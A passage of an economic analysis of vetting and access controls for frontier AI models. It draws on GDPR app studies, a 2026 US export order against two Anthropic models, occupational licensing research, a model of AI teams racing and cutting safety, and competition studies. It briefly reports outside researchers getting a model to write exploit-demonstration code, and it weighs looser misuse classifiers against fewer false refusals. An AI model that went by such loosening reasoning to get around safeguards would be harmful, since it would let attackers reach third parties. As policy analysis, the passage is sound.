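Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the cost to the companies themselves. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the apps available disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and new releases fell by 47.2%. On both Google's store and Apple's, new apps fell from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000 by late 2018.

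Their explanation distinguishes newcomers from existing products. A prospective developer compares an app's expected revenue with its whole cost, including compliance. The owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it and only has to weigh its revenue against the cost of compliance. A successful app therefore survives a rule that would have stopped its owner from building it. Newcomers also react earlier because they can see the rule coming, and new apps became scarcer on both stores before the law took effect.

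The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the attempts comes close to halving the successes. If the same is true of AI start-ups, nobody will be able to identify the successful rivals that vetting costs prevented.

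The headline figure makes the evidence on exit look stronger than it is. The ideal test would compare apps that the law covered with apps that it did not. Janßen and colleagues instead compared developers in the EU with developers in six culturally or linguistically distant countries, such as Japan and India, and found almost no difference. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of the EU apps disappeared, and the share in the other countries ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the law reached far beyond Europe, but a clean-up by Google in the spring of 2018 would produce the same wave of exits. There was a matching fall in new apps on Apple's store, which makes it unlikely that one store's policies explain that fall, but the Apple figures do not cover exits.

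The study also included an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the true effect was probably larger. The survey is the study's most direct evidence that the law itself caused some of the losses.

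Compliance is a large part of an app's total cost because apps are cheap to build, but frontier models cost far more. If training one costs $300 million, spending $3 million a year on vetting raises the first year's cost by 1%, which is unlikely to deter an investor willing to fund the training. Training costs have already kept most small firms out of that market, so vetting can exclude few more.

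The cost would matter more to specialists. For a company that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model to reverse engineering, the same $3 million would be a 60% increase. Specialists are also the most likely to want to sell a restricted capability, because their products offer little else. App developers could avoid the law only by withdrawing, but a specialist can usually avoid the cost of vetting by having its model refuse the riskiest requests, which keeps it in business with a worse product. The leading providers would then face less competition in security and biology, while the market for general assistants would barely change.

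### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments can make vetting compulsory. In June 2026 the US government came close to doing so, though it announced no vetting rule. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the letter forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a government licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

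The order followed the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

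The order did not tell Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an instruction to suspend access by foreign nationals and mentions no procedure for identifying them. But Anthropic could keep serving Americans only if it knew which users were American. According to its later account, the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

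On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let the organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both of Anthropic's models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said this followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

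It is doubtful that the government had the power to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes three published opinions in which the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a ban that covered Canadians. A company that had employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5 sued on 23 June.

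### A provider that does not know its customers

A vetting system would not have been enough to comply with the order. Anthropic's programme for security customers approved organisations, while the order concerned individuals, so it would have applied to only some employees of a forty-person testing firm with two Canadian staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the export rules' definition of a foreign national excludes people who live lawfully in the United States. A French passport therefore does not show whether someone counts as a foreign national, and neither does a driving licence, which usually does not state citizenship.

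Vetting is harder still when software calls a model through the API. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that such a rule could reach internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes requests to the model. The provider sees a request from a company's server but cannot tell which of the company's employees or customers prompted it. The provider would have to rely on the company to check its own users and to promise that it had.

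A provider with no vetting system would have had to cut off all its users, as Anthropic did. Anthropic could still sell its other models, but a start-up with a single product would have lost all its sales for nearly three weeks, or about 5% of a year's revenue, without knowing when the order would end.

A small company would also have found it harder to get its model restored. The government restored Mythos 5 first to a list of named organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, many of which Anthropic already knew through Glasswing. A company that sells access to anyone with a credit card has no such list to offer. Lutnick credited the progress to intense daily talks, and Anthropic has since promised the government dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power for testing, commitments a small company could not match.

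If a government instead made every provider check the nationality of all its users, the cost per user would differ less between large and small providers. Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At the invented price of $5 a check, 200 million users would cost it about $1 billion, or $5 per user, since the fixed $3 million would add less than 2 cents each. A provider with 50,000 users would pay $65 per user. That is 13 times as much, compared with 43 times in the first example, because the small provider could spread its fixed costs over all its users instead of a few specialists. The total cost would also be hardest on a company with many users who pay little or nothing.

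So far the government has acted case by case. It chose Anthropic, a leading provider, because of what its models could do, and a small company with a weaker model would be less likely to receive such a letter. But Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could reach any company selling AI through the cloud, especially tools that find software flaws. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and that being named a trusted partner may be worth more commercially than the trouble it causes. Large companies with lobbyists and government contracts are better placed to negotiate.

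An order like this also puts customers in the position that websites were in under the GDPR. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to map which of their staff can reach a controlled model, directly or through other software, and to prepare for controls on other frontier models. A legal department following that advice has a reason to prefer a provider that already has a checking system and a working relationship with the Commerce Department, so a start-up could lose a contract even if its model is better.

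## What occupational licensing shows about approval that does not travel

About one in five employed adults in the United States holds a licence to do their job (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*). States issue most of these licences, and a licence from one state often isn't valid in another. A nurse who moves from Texas to California must apply for a California licence before doing the same work there, much as a testing firm approved by Anthropic must apply separately to OpenAI. Many states have agreed to accept licences from other states, so economists can study what changes when the second application becomes easier or unnecessary.

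### Why governments license some jobs

The classic argument for licensing, set out in Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), concerns customers who cannot judge quality. Suppose an hour of a trained electrician's work is worth $100 to a householder, an untrained electrician's is worth $60, and the householder cannot tell them apart. Training costs an electrician the equivalent of $15 an hour over a career. Trained and untrained electricians earn the same, so few train, and the going rate falls towards $60. Requiring every electrician to train would raise the value of the work by $40 an hour at a cost of $15. If training added only $10, the requirement would waste $5 an hour.

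Licensing also keeps people out. Some would-be electricians cannot afford the training, which leaves fewer electricians, and those who remain can charge more. A new licensing rule often exempts people who already do the job, so only later entrants bear the cost. Kleiner and Soltas think this fits the common observation that existing workers support licensing. Anthropic did something similar in October, although it had chosen the existing members itself. It moved the Glasswing members into its top tier, while newcomers had to apply.

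### What licences do to prices and quality

Some states license occupations that others do not, such as dental assistants in Minnesota but not Wisconsin, and opticians in Texas but not Louisiana. Kleiner and Soltas treat such differences as arbitrary and compare the same occupation in states where many of its workers hold licences and states where few do. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut the number of people in the occupation by 29%.

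Customers valued licensed work more, but only enough to offset 80% of its higher price. Workers' higher wages covered only 60% of the cost of their required training. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduced the total value workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12%, with workers bearing 70% of the loss.

Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, cite different estimates, in which licensing raises wages by about 5% or 15% and cuts the supply of workers by 17% to 27%. Morris Kleiner co-wrote several of the main studies in this field, so they are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

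The 12% loss applies to occupations that some states license and others do not. For jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, Kleiner and Soltas have to extrapolate, and they estimate that a licence raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also leave out harm to third parties, such as people walking past a dangerous building site. Protecting third parties is the purpose of AI vetting. A hospital that never buys access to Mythos still gains if a criminal cannot use Mythos to attack it. The 12% therefore cannot be used to estimate society's loss from AI vetting.

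Licences may do little for quality where customers have other ways to judge it. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a website where householders hire people for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to JLC's *Research*, a report in the building trade press. The website displayed a worker's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the licence appeared. The licence had little effect compared with prices and reviews. In states with stricter licensing rules, competition was lower and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. A householder can rate a painter fairly well but may not notice bad wiring for years, so ratings probably miss some of what licensing prevents.

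The Comcast paper raises the concern that customers will move to whichever security firm gets early access to a restricted model. If corporate buyers behave like these householders, few will choose a firm because it was approved. A better model could still win clients, because they would see it find more flaws.

The kind of requirement matters too. Jackson (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, found that licensing deters people from entering an occupation largely through fees, minimum ages and education requirements. Jackson suggests that such thresholds have only a mixed connection with skill, which may help explain why licensing improves quality so little. OpenAI's age, ID and security-key rules for individuals are thresholds of this kind. A patient criminal could meet all of them, though the ID would make the criminal easier to trace and the key makes an honest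 user's account harder to steal.

### Moving to another state

A licensed worker who moves to another state may face new exams, fees and paperwork that a move within the state would not require. Johnson and Kleiner (2018), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, give the example of a teacher with ten years' experience in New Hampshire who could not teach in an Illinois public school without substantial new coursework and an apprenticeship. Using survey data from 2005 to 2015, they found that workers in 22 occupations that every state licenses moved between states 28% less often than everyone else.

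Most of that gap had other causes. Hairdressers lose their regular customers when they move, whether or not they cross a state line. Licensed jobs may also attract cautious people, or people who want to stay where they grew up. To remove these effects, Johnson and Kleiner looked only at people who had already moved at least 50 miles, and asked whether they had crossed a state line. The gap fell to 9%, and to 5% when they also left out people still living in the state where they were born.

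Johnson and Kleiner acknowledge that even the 5% may be too high, because they had no change in the rules to study and could not remove every other difference between the groups. In an earlier draft, they put the gap at 36% for occupations with exams that vary by state, and reported that more lawyers moved to states that had agreed to recognise their licences. In the 2018 version, the 36% became 7% and the lawyers' results were too noisy to support a conclusion, so the 36% figure is out of date.

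The gap was 7% in occupations whose exam varied by state and 2% in those with a national exam. It was largest for pharmacists, at about 20%. Most pharmacists work for large firms and have no personal clientele to lose, but they must pass an exam on each state's own pharmacy law.

Physician assistants take only a national exam, yet they too moved between states less than other people. Johnson and Kleiner found this puzzling, and noted that states had no system for recognising one another's physician assistant licences. AI vetting looks somewhat similar, since OpenAI and Anthropic use the same identity checker but do not accept each other's approvals.

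A barrier that holds back individuals can still have very little effect on a whole market. Johnson and Kleiner calculate that if licensed people move 5% less often, the spread of licensing from 15% to 25% of the population between 1980 and 2015 explains only about 1% of the fall in migration between states. In the version they published two years later, they still attributed only a small part of the fall to licensing.

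### The nurses' compact

Since 2000, the Nurse Licensure Compact has let nurses who live in a member state work in any other member state on the same licence, in person or remotely. By 2016, 25 American states had joined.

States joined the nurse licensing compact at different times, and the rules changed only for nurses. *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (DePasquale and Stange, 2016) therefore compares changes in nurses' working lives after their state joined with those of other health workers in the same state. Using data on 1.8 million people, it finds almost no effect. Joining changed the share of nurses in work by at most 0.8 percentage points in either direction.

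They then looked at counties on state borders, where nurses could commute to a hospital in the next state. The compact's effect on the share of nurses working in another member state was between a fall of 1.6 percentage points and a rise of 0.2. In some narrower comparisons, nurses worked 0.9 to 1.7 hours longer a week, but the share who crossed the border still did not rise. Young nurses without children may have moved between states more often after the compact, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell.

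One explanation DePasquale and Stange offer is that getting another state's licence was already fairly cheap. The fee was at most about $250, and the wait for a temporary licence was at most about six weeks. The nurses in their data earned $32,689 a year on average, so a nurse who spent all six weeks without pay would lose about $3,800, fifteen times the fee. But few nurses can have lost that much, since Texas, for example, issued temporary licences in ten days. The compact also removed only part of the burden, because nurses who moved permanently to another member state still had to apply for a licence there, although they could work for one to three months in the meantime.

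For most AI customers, applying for approval is a bigger burden than waiting for it, because they can keep using their current provider in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, a second approval cost the testing firm 5% of a year's AI spending and the lone researcher 15%, while the nurse's fee was under 1% of a year's pay. Pay and spending measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some AI customers face a heavier burden than nurses did. The nurses' result is therefore weak evidence that vetting is harmless.

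Later research on such agreements is also less negative. Oh and Kleiner cite several studies that found that compacts increased the regional supply of nurses and led more doctors to practise in other states.

### Accepting licences from every state

Under universal recognition, a state accepts licences from every other state if the holder meets the accepting state's conditions. The Knee Regulatory Research Center (2024), at West Virginia University, reported that more than half the states had adopted some version of it.

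Researchers disagree about whether recognising out-of-state licences makes people move. *Now You Can Take It with You* (Bae and Timmons, 2023) found that employment among licensed people rose by 0.98 percentage points relative to unlicensed people. Among holders of licences that transfer badly, migration into the adopting states rose by 0.77 points, or 48%, which implies an increase from about 1.6% to 2.4%. *Have license, will travel* (2022) found that people moved from border counties without recognition to neighbouring counties with it, but only eleven taxpayers and twenty-two dependants a year on average. *Licensed to Move* (Jain, 2026) covered 24 states and found no significant effect on migration, but a 0.6% rise in commuting across state lines. It is an undergraduate thesis, so it deserves less weight, but it uses more recent data than the others.

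Bae and Timmons also found some evidence that hourly wages fell, whereas Jain found that wages rose by 3.3%. Wages should fall if recognition mainly brings in competitors. The leading explanation for a rise is that licensed people can now reach better jobs. Because the results differ so much, it would be unwise to predict how mutual recognition between AI providers would affect prices.

The study of doctors is the most relevant to AI. Oh and Kleiner compared Idaho, Montana and South Dakota, which began accepting any American doctor's licence, with eight states that had joined the same earlier medical compact but did not recognise all doctors' licences. Recognition did not lead more doctors to move, but more began practising in two or more states, by travelling or by treating patients remotely. Oh and Kleiner suggest that doctors look further away for extra work because their contracts often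 bar them from working for other hospitals nearby.

Practising medicine in two states at once is much like using two AI providers, which is the behaviour that separate vetting is most likely to discourage.

Recognition may also have helped patients. In the latest version of the paper, Oh and Kleiner report that the share of working-age people with a regular doctor rose by 6.0 percentage points, and the share with problems paying for care fell by 1.5 points. The first figure seems large for a reform in three states, especially since about 80% of American doctors already met the earlier compact's requirements. Other changes in those states may explain part of the increase.

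Conditions on recognition can cancel its benefit. Arizona, Kansas and Mississippi accepted other states' licences only from doctors who lived there, and Oh and Kleiner found no clear effect in the group that included them. The result is less certain because that group had only two states for comparison, but the reasoning is sound because a doctor who has to move before using a licence cannot practise in two states. In a policy brief, the Archbridge Institute (2023) reports a similar pattern for other occupations. Recognition tended to have large effects in states that did not insist that the original state's requirements be "substantially equivalent" to their own. A provider that accepted another's approval but still asked for its own full set of documents would save customers very little.

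Speed seems to matter as well. The Archbridge Institute's summary of Kihwan Bae's research on expedited licences for people who move recommends faster and more flexible processing. Lyons found that speed also matters when people transfer mobile phone numbers.

### How an AI provider differs from a state

A nurse generally needs California's own licence to work there because the state has not joined the nurses' compact. A firm that OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic, so a refusal by an AI provider does less harm than a refusal by a state.

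However, small obstacles may deter more people when they have an alternative. A nurse whose partner takes a job in California usually has to get a licence there or stop nursing. A testing firm that finds OpenAI's forms tiresome can stay with Anthropic and lose only the benefit of having another model. Kleiner and Xu (2025), in *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, similarly found that licensing was a bigger barrier to moving between occupations for people who already had a job than for people who had none. The migration studies may therefore underestimate how much vetting discourages customers who are reasonably satisfied with their current provider.

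A state licence also controls entry to the whole trade, while a customer whom one provider turns down can still use general models and run an open-weight model itself. The difference is smaller for a researcher who works alone and wants to write exploits with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. Competition between providers protects customers only where the providers' rules differ, and both companies open that work only to organisations, so their refusals together have the same effect as a refusal by one licensing board.

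The other big difference is that states license sellers, while AI companies vet buyers. Licensing raises wages because it reduces the number of people selling a service. If vetting reduces the number of customers for a restricted model, the provider has no reason to raise its price and might even lower it. So the 15% wage effect can't be used to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will charge.

Occupational licensing is a better guide to the market for security services, where approved customers sell services to others. If only some testing firms can use the strongest models, they have an advantage over the rest, as licensed electricians do over people who cannot get a licence. The advantage should be smaller than a licence gives, because a firm without access can legally keep working with its existing tools. It would grow if clients or insurers began to require the strongest models.

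### Predictions for AI vetting

To see what the migration estimates would imply, suppose that 20% of customers would normally add another AI provider in a given year, and that one customer in ten needs vetting. All these figures are invented except the 5% and 20% reductions, which come from Johnson and Kleiner's average and their result for pharmacists:

| | No effect from vetting | 5% fewer additions | 20% fewer additions |
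|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vetted customers | 200 add a provider | 190 | 160 |
| 9,000 other customers | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| All customers | 2,000 | 1,990 | 1,960 |

Even the larger effect reduces the total by only 2%. Among vetted customers, rivals would lose 40 of every 200 new accounts, which would seriously hurt a small company that sells only security tools. If more everyday work came to require vetting, the first row would grow, and so would the overall effect.

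Separate vetting probably makes established firms add providers slightly less often, with a larger effect where providers ask for different things. Pharmacists, who faced a different legal exam in each state, had the largest gap. Vetting resembles their situation more when one company wants documents about recent jobs and the other wants its own security controls than when both ask for the same registration papers. If OpenAI and Anthropic began to accept each other's approvals, more customers would probably use both, and few would leave either.

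It is fairly safe to assume that vetting has some deterrent effect, but its size is much less certain. An effect several times larger than 5% would not be surprising for individuals, who spend their own time and money. The best-designed study, on nurses, found almost no effect, but it tested the removal of a small burden. The studies that found larger effects rely on fewer states or shorter periods, and they contradict one another on wages and migration.

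None of this research shows whether vetting shuts out small providers. Every state requires nurses to be licensed, and a small state cannot leave the market even if its licensing board costs too much per nurse, whereas a small AI company can leave if vetting costs too much per user.

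## Whether less competition would weaken pressure for safety

If vetting pushed some small providers out of restricted capabilities and made customers slower to add a second provider, customers would have less choice and might pay more. The effect on public safety would depend on how AI companies behave when they have fewer rivals. Studies of other industries have found that less competition can either improve or reduce safety.

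### How rivals can make a provider more careful

A customer who distrusts a provider can switch if there is a rival. When OpenAI gave way to its users over Daybreak data, those users could already have switched to Anthropic. A company with no rival can more easily wait for bad publicity to pass.

Rivals may also copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic's plan to require phishing-resistant login at its lowest tier came after OpenAI's rule on security keys. Anthropic may have copied OpenAI, or both may have taken the same advice from security specialists.

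A second provider also lets outsiders compare providers, and its engineers have the skill and motive to look for a rival's flaws. The report that preceded June's order on Fable 5 came from Amazon, which develops its own models.

Most of these benefits require only a few competing providers. A second provider lets customers switch and gives regulators a basis for comparison, but a tenth adds little to either benefit. If vetting drove out specialists but left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing, these pressures would mostly remain.

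### Why a race can make teams careless

Rivals may also cut corners to get ahead of one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race. When it is small, cutting corners does.
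- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity", e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

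In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

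The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ set to 1, the formula gives:

| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. Each added rival makes a team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting corners still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

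The formula uses the number of teams and their enmity only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, but they could also build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Companies that want to cooperate on safety can therefore cite this model without defending a market of two or three firms, although they would still face the antitrust questions that Singh raised about Glasswing.

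Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's, the risk with µ and e at 1 rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the team be completely safe. This is the clearest theoretical reason to think that some entrenchment could help, since a company with a large enough lead can be careful without being overtaken.

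Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins. The effect depends on how much skill matters. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the formula for this case gives a risk of 56% for two teams and 72% for five. When µ is 5, so that skill matters far more, the risk falls from 3.0% for two teams to 1.3% for five.

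Vetting would probably change this race very little. The specialists it might exclude, such as a company adapting an open-weight model for reverse engineering, are not trying to build the first very powerful AI. Even if vetting removed a serious contender and cut the field from six to five, the risk in the simplest version of the model would fall only from 83% to 80%. Teams become more careful when they lead in capability. A provider that keeps customers because they don't want to fill in another provider's forms earns more revenue, but its rivals' research is no further behind.

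The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release several AI models a year and can lose business over a bad one. It leaves out customers and regulators. It also assumes that a disaster hurts the team that caused it as badly as everyone else, and that precautions always slow a team down, but some precautions make a product better, such as training that stops a coding agent from deleting files.

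### Hospitals that had to compete

Studies of hospitals include customers, which the race model leaves out. Until 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS) mostly sent patients needing planned treatment to a local hospital. From January 2006, these patients had the right to choose from at least four hospitals. The NHS was also moving to a fixed payment per patient based on diagnosis, so hospitals could compete for patients on quality but not on price.

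*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many others nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The gap in deaths from all causes was similar, and there was no detectable rise in hospital spending. Gaynor and colleagues valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

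Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) explain in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* that researchers study heart-attack patients because they are emergencies and do not choose their hospital. If patients could choose, the sickest might pick the best hospitals and make them look worse. The method works only if competing for planned patients improves the whole hospital, for instance through better managers or shared scanners. If the 2.3-point result is right, competition for planned patients also protected heart-attack patients.

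That result has not held up well. Moscelli and colleagues followed 288,279 heart-attack patients, 214,103 stroke patients and 91,005 hip-fracture patients from 2002 to 2010. Gaynor and colleagues had compared only two financial years. Moscelli and colleagues also adjusted for the type of heart attack or stroke, and allowed the effect of factors such as age on survival to change after 2006. After these adjustments, they found no statistically significant effect of the reform on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the margin of error only just excludes zero.

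The clearest gain was in hip fractures, which may matter. The usual treatment is a hip replacement, often done by the same staff in the same department as planned hip replacements, for which competition grew markedly in those years. This suggests that competition helps people who cannot choose their provider mainly when they share staff and equipment with people who can.

An earlier NHS experiment had the opposite result. Between 1991 and 1999, hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that hospitals with more rivals had shorter waiting times, but worse results for heart-attack patients. Death rates for these patients fell everywhere, but more slowly where there was more competition. Hospitals put more effort into waiting times, which buyers could see, and less into aspects of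 care that buyers couldn't see.

The American studies that Moscelli and colleagues review have equally mixed results. In one, competition for patients in managed-care insurance plans reduced deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while competition for patients on Medicare, the public programme for older people, increased them. In another, competitive areas had fewer heart-attack deaths but worse care for people with dementia. In a third, published report cards on hospitals reduced deaths among the sicker heart-bypass patients in competitive areas. Competition seems to reduce deaths more reliably when someone measures and publishes death rates.

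### Banks that had something to lose

Research on banks offers a reason to think that market power makes firms careful. In the United States, government insurance repays depositors when a bank fails, and until the early 1990s every bank paid the same rate for it, however risky its business. If a bank took big risks, its owners kept any gains, while the insurer covered much of any loss. One restraint on owners was the bank's charter value, the future profits they expected from owning a bank in a protected market, which they would lose if it failed.

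Suppose a bank can either earn a safe $5 million or take a gamble with an even chance of earning $20 million or ruining the bank. If its charter is worth $40 million, playing safe leaves the owners with $45 million, and the gamble leaves them with $30 million on average. If competition has cut the charter's value to $5 million, playing safe leaves them with $10 million and the gamble $12.5 million on average, so they will want to gamble.

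Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why the deposit insurance system worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into major problems in the early 1980s. The working paper, Keeley (1988), drew on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Furlong and Kwan (2006) report in *Sources of Bank Charter Value* that Keeley found the average charter value fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Charter values tended to fall where states relaxed their limits on branches, but opening a state to out-of-state banks had no statistically significant effect. Banks whose charters had lost value took more risk.

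The same two economists, Furlong and Kwan (2005), had tested the link on later data, from 1986 to 2003, in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*. They found that a valuable charter restrained banks' risk-taking at first, but did so less and less, even though charters were becoming more valuable. Over those years regulators had made banks hold more capital and had begun to charge riskier banks more for insurance. Once such rules make risk-taking expensive, the amount of profit a bank has to protect matters less.

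Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that Keeley and later theorists had looked only at how banks compete for deposits. Banks also compete to lend, and a bank with few rivals can charge its borrowers more. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that pays $130 or a risky one that is equally likely to pay $150 or nothing. If it has to repay $105, the safe project leaves it $25 and the risky one $22.50 on average. If it has to repay $115, the safe project leaves $15 and the risky one $17.50. The higher rate gives the business a reason to choose the risky project, so more of the bank's loans fail.

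*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, both among about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and among about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. The American data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether concentration came before the risk. Weak banks may have merged, for example, and made their markets more concentrated.

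Studies of banking have not settled how competition affects financial stability. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depend systematically on how researchers define competition and stability. Banking research therefore has no general finding that a regulator could apply to AI companies.

### Harm to buyers and harm to everyone else

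Competition reduces harms that buyers can see and have to bear, but it does much less about harms that buyers cannot see or that fall on other people. This helps explain the hospital and bank studies. Patients notice long waits and have to put up with them, so hospitals with rivals shortened waits even in the 1990s. Depositors had little reason to care whether their bank was gambling, because the insurer would repay them.

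| Failure by an AI provider | Who notices | Who bears the harm | Probable effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a legitimate request | The customer, at once | The customer | Fewer refusals |
| Outages, lost access, wrong answers | The customer, sometimes late | Mostly the customer | Improvement where the customer can check |
| Helping an attacker | Often nobody | A stranger | Little improvement, possibly more misuse |

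The effect of competition is clearest for false refusals. A security worker who cannot get malware analysed knows it within seconds and can try another provider. Whatever its other motives, Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen Fable 5's biology block two months after launch, and a monopolist would have had less reason to act so quickly.

Reliability is more mixed, because customers notice some failures more easily than others. They noticed June's shutdown immediately, and those with a second provider could carry on working. They are less likely to notice when a model misses a flaw in their code, because nothing happens until an attacker finds it. A missed flaw is more like a hospital's death rate in the 1990s, which buyers had little way to judge. Independent tests such as AISI's partly serve the same purpose as the hospital report cards, by publishing results that buyers could not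 produce themselves.

Competition could weaken safeguards against misuse. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model is usually not a customer of the model's provider, and may never learn which model they used, so it cannot punish the provider by switching to a competitor. Honest customers, meanwhile, want fewer refusals, and a provider can satisfy them by making its classifier less strict.

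A hypothetical provider that receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day shows how uneven the pressure is. A strict classifier blocks 10% of the harmless requests and 99% of the harmful ones. A looser classifier blocks 2% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones. If the provider switched to the looser one, customers would notice and appreciate the 80,000 fewer wrong refusals a day, but they would not see that the number of harmful requests getting through had risen from one to ten.

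Vetting eases this conflict because a provider can relax its safeguards for people it has checked and keep them strict for everyone else. But it also lets providers cut corners in a new way, by asking applicants for less, and competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for security customers might push them to do so. Over 2026 both admitted more people while adding requirements such as security keys, which is encouraging. Neither publishes how many approved accounts went on to misuse a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks got better.

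A provider does bear some of the harm it does to others, because it can lose its reputation, face lawsuits, or receive an order like the one in June. By Keeley's argument, a company expecting years of large profits has more to lose from such an order than a start-up with one product and six months of cash, so entrenchment could make the leaders more cautious. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the public would bear the rest of the harm from a large enough disaster, much as the deposit insurer did. And without a government willing to enforce penalties, a profitable incumbent would have little to fear from harming people who are not its customers.

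### The spring of 2026

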